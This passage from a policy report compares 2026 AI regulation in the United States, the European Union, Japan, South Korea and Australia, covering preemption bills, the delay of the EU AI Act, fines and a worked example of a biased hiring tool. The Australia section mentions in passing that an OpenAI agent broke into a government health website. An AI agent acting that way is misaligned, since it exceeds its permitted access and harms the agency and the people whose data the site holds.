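Federal pressure probably helped weaken the act, but it is hard to know how much. Polis had supported the ten-year moratorium even though it would have blocked his own state's law, so he may have wanted a weaker act anyway. The law firm McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement (McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*).

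### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Unlike the moratorium, which offered opponents nothing in return for giving up state laws, the draft would have made safety plans, incident reports and audits compulsory nationwide.

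The federal duties would have been stricter than California's in important ways. Large developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the act passing, and again every six months. The auditor would have judged both whether the company had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate. CAISI would have licensed the auditors, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year instead of about $15 million. Bullock thinks licensing matters because Illinois lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. He also points out that the draft does not clearly require a company to do anything if the auditor finds its precautions inadequate.

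The dispute over preemption was mostly about how many state laws it would override. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says that the bipartisan AI draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

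Bullock expects that courts would have gone much further. He compares the draft with a federal law that barred states from regulating slaughterhouses. Under that law, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state law about chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks they would almost certainly strike down a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

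He concluded that the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because it would also block laws that states might pass over the following three years. He would have considered it a reasonable compromise if it had replaced only the three frontier laws. The draft lost most of its potential allies because of the preemption clause.

Safety groups were among the first to object. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned the current floor for state AI laws into a "federal ceiling". Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats also opposed it within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The unions objected even though the draft required 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor.

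The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups also opposed the draft. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. AI companies disagree about preemption. xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium.

### Online safety laws in exchange

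Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the White House was negotiating a different deal with senators in June. The deal would block state AI laws for three years, and in return Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (which deals with unauthorised AI copies of people's voices and likenesses) and age checks for internet users. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the drafting, and free speech groups objected.

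The offer might have won over parents' groups and musicians, but none of the three online safety measures deals with catastrophic risk. If the package had blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act, frontier developers would have lost their main safety duties without gaining new ones. The package had not become law by the end of November.

### The FRONTIER Act and the midterms

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a much narrower preemption clause. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), states could not give AI developers new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but could still regulate how people use AI.

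The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could demand a quick hearing. Anthropic had no such process when the government imposed export controls on its models in June.

The bill's definition of a frontier model uses the same computing threshold as California's. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that threshold, according to Kaplan's figures. Officials could raise the threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

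LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws very unlikely for the next two years. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive but that a federal standard is possible. To enact one, Democrats will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. They will also need enough Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 required to overcome a filibuster.

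Trahan has already changed her position. On 19 November, she called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. This would address Carson's complaint about a ceiling, but companies would lose much of the uniformity they wanted, because any state could still pass stricter laws than Congress.

Deciding which laws are more protective would also be hard. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while a state gave them three days but covered fewer kinds of incident. The state's law would be stricter on timing but narrower in scope, and a court might have to decide whether it stayed in force.

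## The European Union: the delay of the AI Act

The European Union had many more AI rules to remove than the Trump administration, which had few at the federal level. In 2024 the EU had passed the AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law in the world. Within a year, many European leaders worried that the act would slow growth. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's most demanding requirements, six days before they were due to take effect.

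### How the act works

The AI Act regulates most AI according to what people use it for. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The EU bans the worst practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for photographs to build facial recognition databases. It barely regulates most other AI, such as spam filters.

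Most of the paperwork concerns high-risk systems, meaning AI used where errors can seriously harm people. Some are used for purposes the act lists, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must check the quality of its training data, document how the system works, keep records, and make sure that a person can oversee it. It must also show that the software is accurate and secure. Before the first sale, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against all these requirements. For most of the listed uses, it can do this itself.

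The act states these requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical details. A company that follows an official standard gets a "presumption of conformity", as the European Commission explains. Regulators then assume that it has obeyed the law unless they can show otherwise. Companies can comply without a standard, but they have to work out for themselves what is good enough.

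The act's transparency duties also require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, to label deepfakes, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

Finally, the act regulates general-purpose models, regardless of how people use them. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the European rules are more likely to cover the efficient frontier models that California's law misses.

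### Why the Commission changed course

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He estimated that the EU needed at least €750 billion of extra investment a year, and argued that overlapping technology laws, including the AI Act, held back young companies. He also blamed expensive energy and fragmented capital markets for Europe's economic problems. A year later, he called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

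The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 combined its €200 billion investment target with a promise to apply the AI Act in a simple, "innovation-friendly" way. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had announced the target at the Paris summit that February. She expected about €150 billion to come from private investors, so the Commission did not control most of the money.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed one.

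Industry also shaped the details. The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), wrote that several of the proposed amendments "directly respond to positions the KIBV has advocated for". Politicians also applied pressure. Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was impeding industrial uses of AI.

The American government also complained about European technology laws. Vance had attacked them in Paris, and in April 2025 American diplomats objected to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Washington's think tanks argue that the act mainly burdens American companies. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, points out that American firms are the leading suppliers of models and AI systems to Europe, and warns that compliance costs and fines could deter American investment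 in AI.

American pressure probably did not decide the outcome. The rules for general-purpose models, which mostly affect American companies, stayed on schedule. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please the US government, it would have delayed those rules first.

The Commission gave a more mundane reason for the delay: the EU and its member states were behind in preparing for the act. According to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025, and many countries had failed to name the authorities that would enforce it.

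AI developers who answered the Commission's consultation named missing standards and guidance as their main obstacle. In a separate panel of small businesses, 30% reported uncertainty about which rules applied to them, while only 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated requirements. These companies seem to have been troubled less by strict rules than by not knowing what the rules required. This fits the complement hypothesis, that clear rules help businesses, at least as well as it fits the idea that regulation itself was holding them back.

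### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Members of the European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Council, where national governments vote, approved the Digital Omnibus on 29 June. The table lists the main dates from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) alongside the original ones.

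| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
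| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation for every country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The listed uses therefore got 16 more months and the regulated products got 12. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards or other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know when the duties start, but they may have to comply without standards if the standards bodies are late again.

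For some products, the delay could amount to a permanent exemption. The act's high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless the developer later significantly changes its design. If a company launches its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling new copies of the same design after the duties begin in December without meeting the requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to launch before August 2026 to be exempt. However, high-risk systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030, even if they were on the market before the duties began.

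Most AI products change often, so many will eventually lose this exemption. But the exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid large redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make the product safer.

### What it softened

The Omnibus also made several duties lighter:

- Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a "sufficient" level of it.
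- A developer that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk category must still register it, but with less information.
- AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- AI in machinery moves out of the act's main regime and into machinery law. The Commission must write matching safety requirements there by August 2028.
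- For other regulated products, the Commission can switch off individual duties where existing product law protects people equally well.
- All small and medium-sized businesses without partner or linked companies can use a simplified quality management system, which the act had reserved for the very smallest firms.
- Companies that have just outgrown the small-business category get simpler documentation and lower maximum fines.

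Legislators were stricter than the Commission on three points. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempt systems and replacing companies' duty on staff training with a duty on governments to encourage it. It had also proposed six extra months for marking AI-generated content, and legislators allowed four.

More companies may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in their systems. This change is hard to classify because it could make AI fairer but also means that more companies handle such data. Businesses had wanted permission whenever the processing was "necessary", but the law kept the stricter test of "strictly necessary".

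### What it kept and added

The transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes began in August 2026 as planned. The Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses that the extra months for marking content do not apply to the other transparency duties. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks welcomed the delay but still had to comply by August with the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

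Legislators also banned the sale of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It also covers a general image generator if users can easily and repeatedly get such images from it and its developer has not taken reasonable precautions. Anyone who deliberately uses AI to make this material also breaks the law, even if the tool itself is legal.

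The AI Office gained the most from the Omnibus. It already supervised general-purpose models and, in certain cases, systems that a developer built on its own model, such as a chatbot. The Omnibus extends this supervision to systems built on the model by another company in the same corporate group, and to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems that banks, police forces and courts use.

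The law that delayed the AI Act also strengthened the EU's regulator, the AI Office. For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, order access to a system and restrict its sale. It can fine companies that break the rules and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse an inspection. The British and American institutes have none of these powers.

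Whether the office can use these powers depends partly on its staff. The Commission estimated that centralising this supervision would take 55 full-time posts in Brussels and save 117 in national governments. The Omnibus promises the office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

### How much a high-risk system costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. The Commission's staff paper on the Omnibus gives lower figures, based on a 2021 impact assessment. It estimates that compliance costs about €10,000 for a company that already follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 if the system needs verification, for a total of about €13,000 to €17,500.

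All of these numbers are forecasts. According to the staff paper, there were "no reliable calculations" of what the act costs businesses, because most of it did not yet apply.

The table applies both ranges to two invented companies. The small one has revenue of €2 million and sells one high-risk system, while the large one has revenue of €2 billion and sells twenty.

| Estimated cost per system | Share of the small firm's revenue | Share of the large firm's revenue |
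|---|---|---|
| €13,000–17,500 (Commission staff paper) | 0.65–0.88% | 0.013–0.018% |
| €23,850–40,400 (reported by Mills) | 1.2–2.0% | 0.024–0.040% |

Relative to revenue, the burden on the small firm is fifty times heavier, because its rival has a thousand times the revenue but only twenty times as many systems. If the small firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the cost at the highest estimate would equal a fifth of a year's profit, which is unpleasant but unlikely to ruin the company.

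The cost to a start-up could be much higher than the Commission's estimate, which leaves out the quality management system that the act requires, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that a small or medium-sized firm using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. That would be 20% of the firm's revenue.

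According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller's figure includes hundreds of thousands of euros for setting up such a system. Commission staff said counting this would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had one. That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical scanners, but much less so for a five-person company selling recruitment software.

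Mueller's estimate of €31 billion for the whole economy was far too high, even if his figure for an individual firm was possible. The think tank CEPS (2021), whose researchers worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that he had applied the maximum cost to all investment in AI, although the main duties cover only about 10% of systems. The Omnibus extends simplified quality management to more small businesses, which addresses the cost that the Commission had left out.

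The Commission's figure also excludes indirect costs. The German MEP Voss (2022) asked why it did not count small businesses that would decide not to invest in AI at all. Such losses could easily exceed the cost of paperwork, but they are harder to measure. Compliance estimates also do not subtract the value of preventing harm, such as a faulty system rejecting a qualified applicant.

### How much the delay saves

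The staff paper estimates that waiting for standards would save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year. The calculation starts with a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the act early. The staff concluded that compliance would cost 34% more on average without standards, and multiplied that percentage by the expected yearly cost of the high-risk rules.

The 34% figure is not very reliable. Taking the midpoint of each range that companies chose, and counting those that gave no estimate as expecting no increase, gives the same number. Companies that gave no estimate made up 40% of the answers, and excluding them raises the average to about 57%. The survey had only 44 respondents, and judging by the percentages, either 15 or 30 of them probably answered this question.

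The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save a total of €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of the savings would come from ending companies' duty to train their staff about AI, which it assumed cost the average company €1,000 a year. Since legislators kept a weaker version of the duty, businesses will probably save less than the Commission estimated.

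Even the highest estimate for the delay, €204 million a year, is about a thousandth of the €200 billion the Commission hopes to raise for AI. If the high-risk rules are a serious obstacle to growth, they must do most of the damage by deterring investors and companies.

The direct cost is smaller still for frontier developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even Parliament's strictest proposals for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules at the time, but its estimate would have to be far too low for compliance to be a major expense for these companies.

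### AI products that reached Europe late

European customers have had to wait for several well-known AI products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July. Ireland's data protection regulator had said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy.

In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can require large platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple argued that such a requirement could endanger users' privacy and security. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later.

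Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next image-processing models in the EU, and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main dispute was about whether privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta's AI assistant launched in the EU in March 2025, well over a year after its American debut, and had fewer features at first.

These delays are a real loss, and they show that companies sometimes withhold products from a market as large as the EU. But the companies cited privacy and competition law. The AI Act's high-risk duties have never applied to anyone, so postponing them would not have brought any of these products to Europe sooner.

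The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delay or withhold some models in Britain as well as in the EU. Britain has no AI act but kept most of the EU's privacy law after Brexit, so privacy law may explain some of the delays in both places.

A company may also delay a product to put pressure on regulators. Apple and Meta were both in disputes with the EU at the time, and customers who can't get a product are more sympathetic to the company's complaints. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is due to a real legal obstacle or is a bargaining tactic.

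### Weaker protection or just more time

Critics of the Omnibus disagree about whether it went too far or not far enough. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that digital rights groups think the EU's wider deregulation drive goes too far, while businesses find it slow and complicated. During the Commission's consultation, consumer associations and others warned that delaying the Act would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already spent that money, while less prepared competitors can put off the expense for another 16 months.

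The Delors Centre, a think tank, argued that the Commission should have carried out a proper impact assessment before proposing the changes. The fragile savings estimates support this complaint.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". On this view, a company that could not afford to comply in 2026 will face much the same problem in December 2027.

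The Commission responded to concerns about protection by calling its amendments technical. Its staff wrote that they had designed the measures to "preserve the same standard" for fundamental rights. The Omnibus attributes the delay to missing standards and authorities, and makes the Commission responsible for having support ready in time.

This is a reasonable defence of the rules that will apply from December 2027, which are mostly the ones the EU passed in 2024, but a poor answer to someone rejected by a faulty hiring system before then. That person can still use discrimination and privacy law, but the AI Act will not yet require the developer to have tested the system or documented how it works. If the developer never changes the design significantly, the Act may never require this.

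The Omnibus leaves most of the high-risk requirements alone, as Raposo says, but the extra time has some value because the main complaint is missing guidance. If the standards arrive in 2027, small companies will have a cheaper way to comply. The Commission has also begun a broader "Digital Fitness Check" of the EU's technology laws and expects to propose more changes, so companies may hope for another delay and put off preparing again.

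## Japan and South Korea: laws written to promote AI

Japan and South Korea drafted their AI laws with growth in mind, whereas the EU wrote its AI Act mainly to protect people and later delayed much of it for the sake of growth. Japan's law contains no penalties. South Korea's law creates binding duties, but the government decided not to fine companies for at least the first year. By late 2026, Japan was planning binding rules for powerful models, and South Korea had not yet decided whether to delay fines again.

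### Japan's AI Promotion Act

In early 2024, the Japanese government seemed to favour strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. By the time parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, the government was more worried about falling behind. The Cabinet Office justified the act by writing that Japan was "lagging behind in AI development and use", though it added that many citizens were concerned about AI.

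The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), in Japanese Law Translation's official English version, tells businesses to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through "active utilization" of AI. Their only firm duty under the act is to cooperate with the government's AI measures. The public is also supposed to cooperate and to take more interest in AI.

The act gives officials little power over a company that misbehaves. They must write guidelines on the proper use of AI and study cases where improper use has violated people's rights. They can then give companies guidance and advice, but they cannot demand documents, order a product off the market or impose a fine. The act probably also covers foreign companies, judging by the parliamentary discussions that Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes.

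A Japanese company might follow the advice anyway. It may want government contracts or good relations with the ministry that regulates its industry, and bad publicity could drive away customers. A foreign developer with few staff or customers in Japan has less reason to follow it.

The act also required a national AI plan, which the AI Strategic Headquarters drafts and the Cabinet approves. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. The government adopted the first plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision about six months later because AI had advanced so quickly. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Mythos model in mind, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers.

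The act commits the government to finance its AI measures but sets no budget or growth target.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament merged 20 competing bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, making South Korea the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI law.

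The stated purpose of South Korea's act, set out in its first article, includes human rights and dignity as well as "national competitiveness" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). But 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article for a South Korean state research institute, finds that the act leans towards industry. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) supports this reading, with seventeen articles on developing AI and its industry and ten on ethics and trust.

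The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk AI. It covers AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas the act lists, such as drinking water, medical devices, school assessment, loans and employment. Companies that provide it need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain its results, protections for users and human oversight. They must publish the main points of these measures and keep records for five years.

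Separate duties apply to the most heavily trained models. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by a South Korean law firm, a model qualifies only if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to affect basic rights widely and significantly. Its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The computing threshold is the same as California's, so it excludes the same efficient frontier models.

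The ministry can inspect a company's premises and records if it suspects a violation. What happens next depends on the duty:

| Violation | First consequence |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Not labelling AI-generated content | Corrective order |
| Not taking the required precautions with high-impact AI | Corrective order |
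| Not assessing or reporting the risks of a very heavily trained model | Corrective order |
| Not appointing a representative in South Korea, for large foreign companies | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Disobeying a corrective order | Fine of up to 30 million won |

The maximum fine of 30 million won is about $20,000, a fiftieth of California's maximum. A foreign company needs a South Korean representative once it earns 10 billion won a year from AI services or meets another of the law's criteria. For a company earning exactly that amount, the maximum fine would be 0.3% of its AI revenue. A corrective order could cost much more if it forced the company to withdraw or rebuild a product.

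The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, except in serious cases such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill 500 jobs. The tool has learned from the chain's past decisions. It shortlists 30% of the men who apply but only 18% of equally qualified women, and a newspaper finds out.

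In Japan, the government could study the case and advise the software company to correct the tool and the supermarket to stop using it until then. Both could ignore this advice without risking a penalty under the AI Promotion Act.

In South Korea, the software company should have checked before the sale whether the tool was high-impact, told its customers that it was, and taken the required precautions. If it skipped the precautions, the ministry could order it to take them and fine it if it refused. The act probably would not cover the supermarket, because it regulates companies that provide AI and excludes those that only use it. Even if the supermarket had built the tool itself, it would not have had to give notice, because that duty does not cover AI that a provider uses for its own internal business.

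The software company might also argue that its tool is not high-impact. The act names employment as an area where AI can be high-impact, but AJP, a South Korean news agency, reported in January 2026 that the government thought only highly autonomous vehicles (Level 4 or above) then met the threshold. The company can ask the ministry to decide. If the ministry agreed that the tool was not high-impact, almost none of these duties would apply.

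A company that did everything the act requires could still sell a biased tool. It could have a risk plan, a human supervisor and five years of records without ever comparing how the tool treats men and women. The act encourages companies to assess the effects of high-impact AI on basic rights but does not require them to. Government agencies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment. This gives a good incentive to a company that sells to the state, but does little for one whose customers are supermarkets.

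The rejected women would have a better chance under older employment laws, which ban sex discrimination in hiring in both countries. South Korea's AI act could also help them indirectly, because the company's records might show what it knew about the bias.

If all this happened during the grace period, the ministry would normally not investigate the company. It could still investigate by treating the case as a human rights violation, but only if it decided the discrimination was serious enough.

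### South Korea's first year

Civil society groups and businesses criticised the rules before they took effect. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reports that campaigners called the draft regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because they thought the category with safety duties was too narrow. Industry representatives said it would make South Korean AI less competitive. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) argued that the act's definition of an AI system was too broad and that the rules should cover only systems that create new problems.

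The ministry issued guidelines on the main duties and opened a help desk for companies, according to the U.S. Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (2026). The help desk has received more than 1,000 questions. Many companies evidently want to know what the law requires, although so many questions could also mean that the law is badly written.

Amendments that took effect in July mostly helped the industry or AI users. According to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), public bodies must now consider AI products first when buying, and the state must support people who struggle to use AI. 이 (2026) reports in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* that a further amendment in October requires publicly funded projects to share their AI training data through a national platform.

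Members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, some to tighten the rules and others to relax them (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact, which would extend the act's coverage of employment beyond hiring. Others would relax the rules, for example by ending the labelling duty when AI only corrects colours or fills in a background. All nine were still at an early stage in August.

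In November, the ministry also set out plans to make AI data centres easier to build, according to 박 (2026), in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*. Data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the Seoul region would be exempt from an assessment of their effect on the power grid, and their permits would be processed together.

김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*, reports that on 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period, which ends in January 2027. The federation complained that the transparency standards were unclear and that the ministry had not finalised its detailed rules on high-impact AI. One developer worried about building a system to provisional standards and having to rebuild it when they changed.

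This is the strongest argument for an extension. The fines are so low that rebuilding a product could easily cost a company more than breaking the law. As with the EU's missing standards, the remedy is to finish the rules. An extension without a deadline for finishing them could leave companies just as unprepared a year later.

김 also cites a survey in which only 2% of 101 start-ups had a compliance plan and were preparing to follow it. The survey dates from January or earlier, so it cannot show whether the grace period helped start-ups prepare.

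A study group that the ministry convened for about eight months, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society, drafted changes to the act. The draft would clarify who counts as a developer, a provider or a user, but keep regulation to a minimum, according to 박 (2026), in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*. The group reasoned that AI services had caused no particular problems so far and that global competition was fierce. The first reason is weak because the ministry has suspended nearly all investigations, so it is unlikely to discover many problems. The group did not discuss the grace period, and in early December the government had not announced whether it would extend the period.

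South Korea can be much tougher under other laws. In February 2025, its privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app over possible violations of privacy law. A suspension like this hurts a company that depends on gaining new users far more than a $20,000 fine would.

### Japan plans binding rules

Japan's act requires the government to review it in light of international trends and other changes, and a Cabinet Office working group took up the review in autumn 2026. On 11 November, the group considered a draft that would require companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the state. The draft would also let the government make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

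A week later, the group published an outline for revising the AI law to address AI that could help with cyberattacks or attacks using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports that the revisions would cover foreign companies and penalize only those that failed to report or disobeyed an order. A company that did both as required would therefore not be penalized just because its model turned out to be dangerous.

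This would still be much stricter than the current act, but parliament has not yet passed any of it. Much would depend on whether the law measured performance by what models can do or, like South Korea's, by computing power.

For most other AI, Japan still relies on voluntary guidance. Two ministries plan to update their guidelines for businesses in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The new version would advise companies to give AI agents as few permissions as possible and to keep the ability to stop any agent that malfunctions.

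### Cooperation or delayed enforcement

Both countries also have AI safety institutes, but only South Korea's AI law mentions one. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides for the institute, so abolishing it would presumably require parliament to change the law. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act and is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow.

Japan's reliance on cooperation is cheap and lets officials change their advice quickly. It works best with companies that care about their reputation in Japan, since others can refuse to cooperate. South Korean officials can enforce legal duties against such companies, but have mostly chosen not to so far.

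Japan was moving towards tighter rules in 2026, at least for powerful models. South Korea had not tightened its approach overall, though some legislators wanted to. Its original plan already allowed fines in ordinary cases from January 2027, unless the government extends the grace period.

Neither development would do much for the women the hiring tool rejected. Japan's proposed duties concern cyberattacks and terrorism, so the developer of a biased hiring tool would still receive advice at most. In South Korea, the end of the grace period would help only if the ministry accepted that such tools are high-impact and investigated the companies that sell them.

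## Australia: mandatory guardrails proposed and dropped

In September 2024, Australia's Labor government proposed AI rules broader than the laws Japan and South Korea went on to pass. Fifteen months later, it chose to rely on existing law instead, without having introduced a bill. It changed its policy again in July 2026. By then, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website, but the government did not yet know.

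### The ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI:

1. Make someone accountable for following the rules, and publish how this works.
2. Look for risks and reduce them.
3. Protect the system, and check the quality and origin of its data.
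4. Test the system before deployment and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene.
6. Tell users when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its content.
7. Give the people it affects a way to challenge the outcome.
8. Share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment to show compliance with the guardrails.

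The last of these resembles the EU's main requirement for high-risk systems. According to Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, organisations would have had to do the assessment before putting a system on the market and repeat it periodically.

The guardrails would have bound organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. For example, if a supermarket used hiring software that unfairly rejected women, both the supermarket and the software company would probably have had duties, and the women could have challenged the result. South Korea's act probably does not cover a supermarket in that position.

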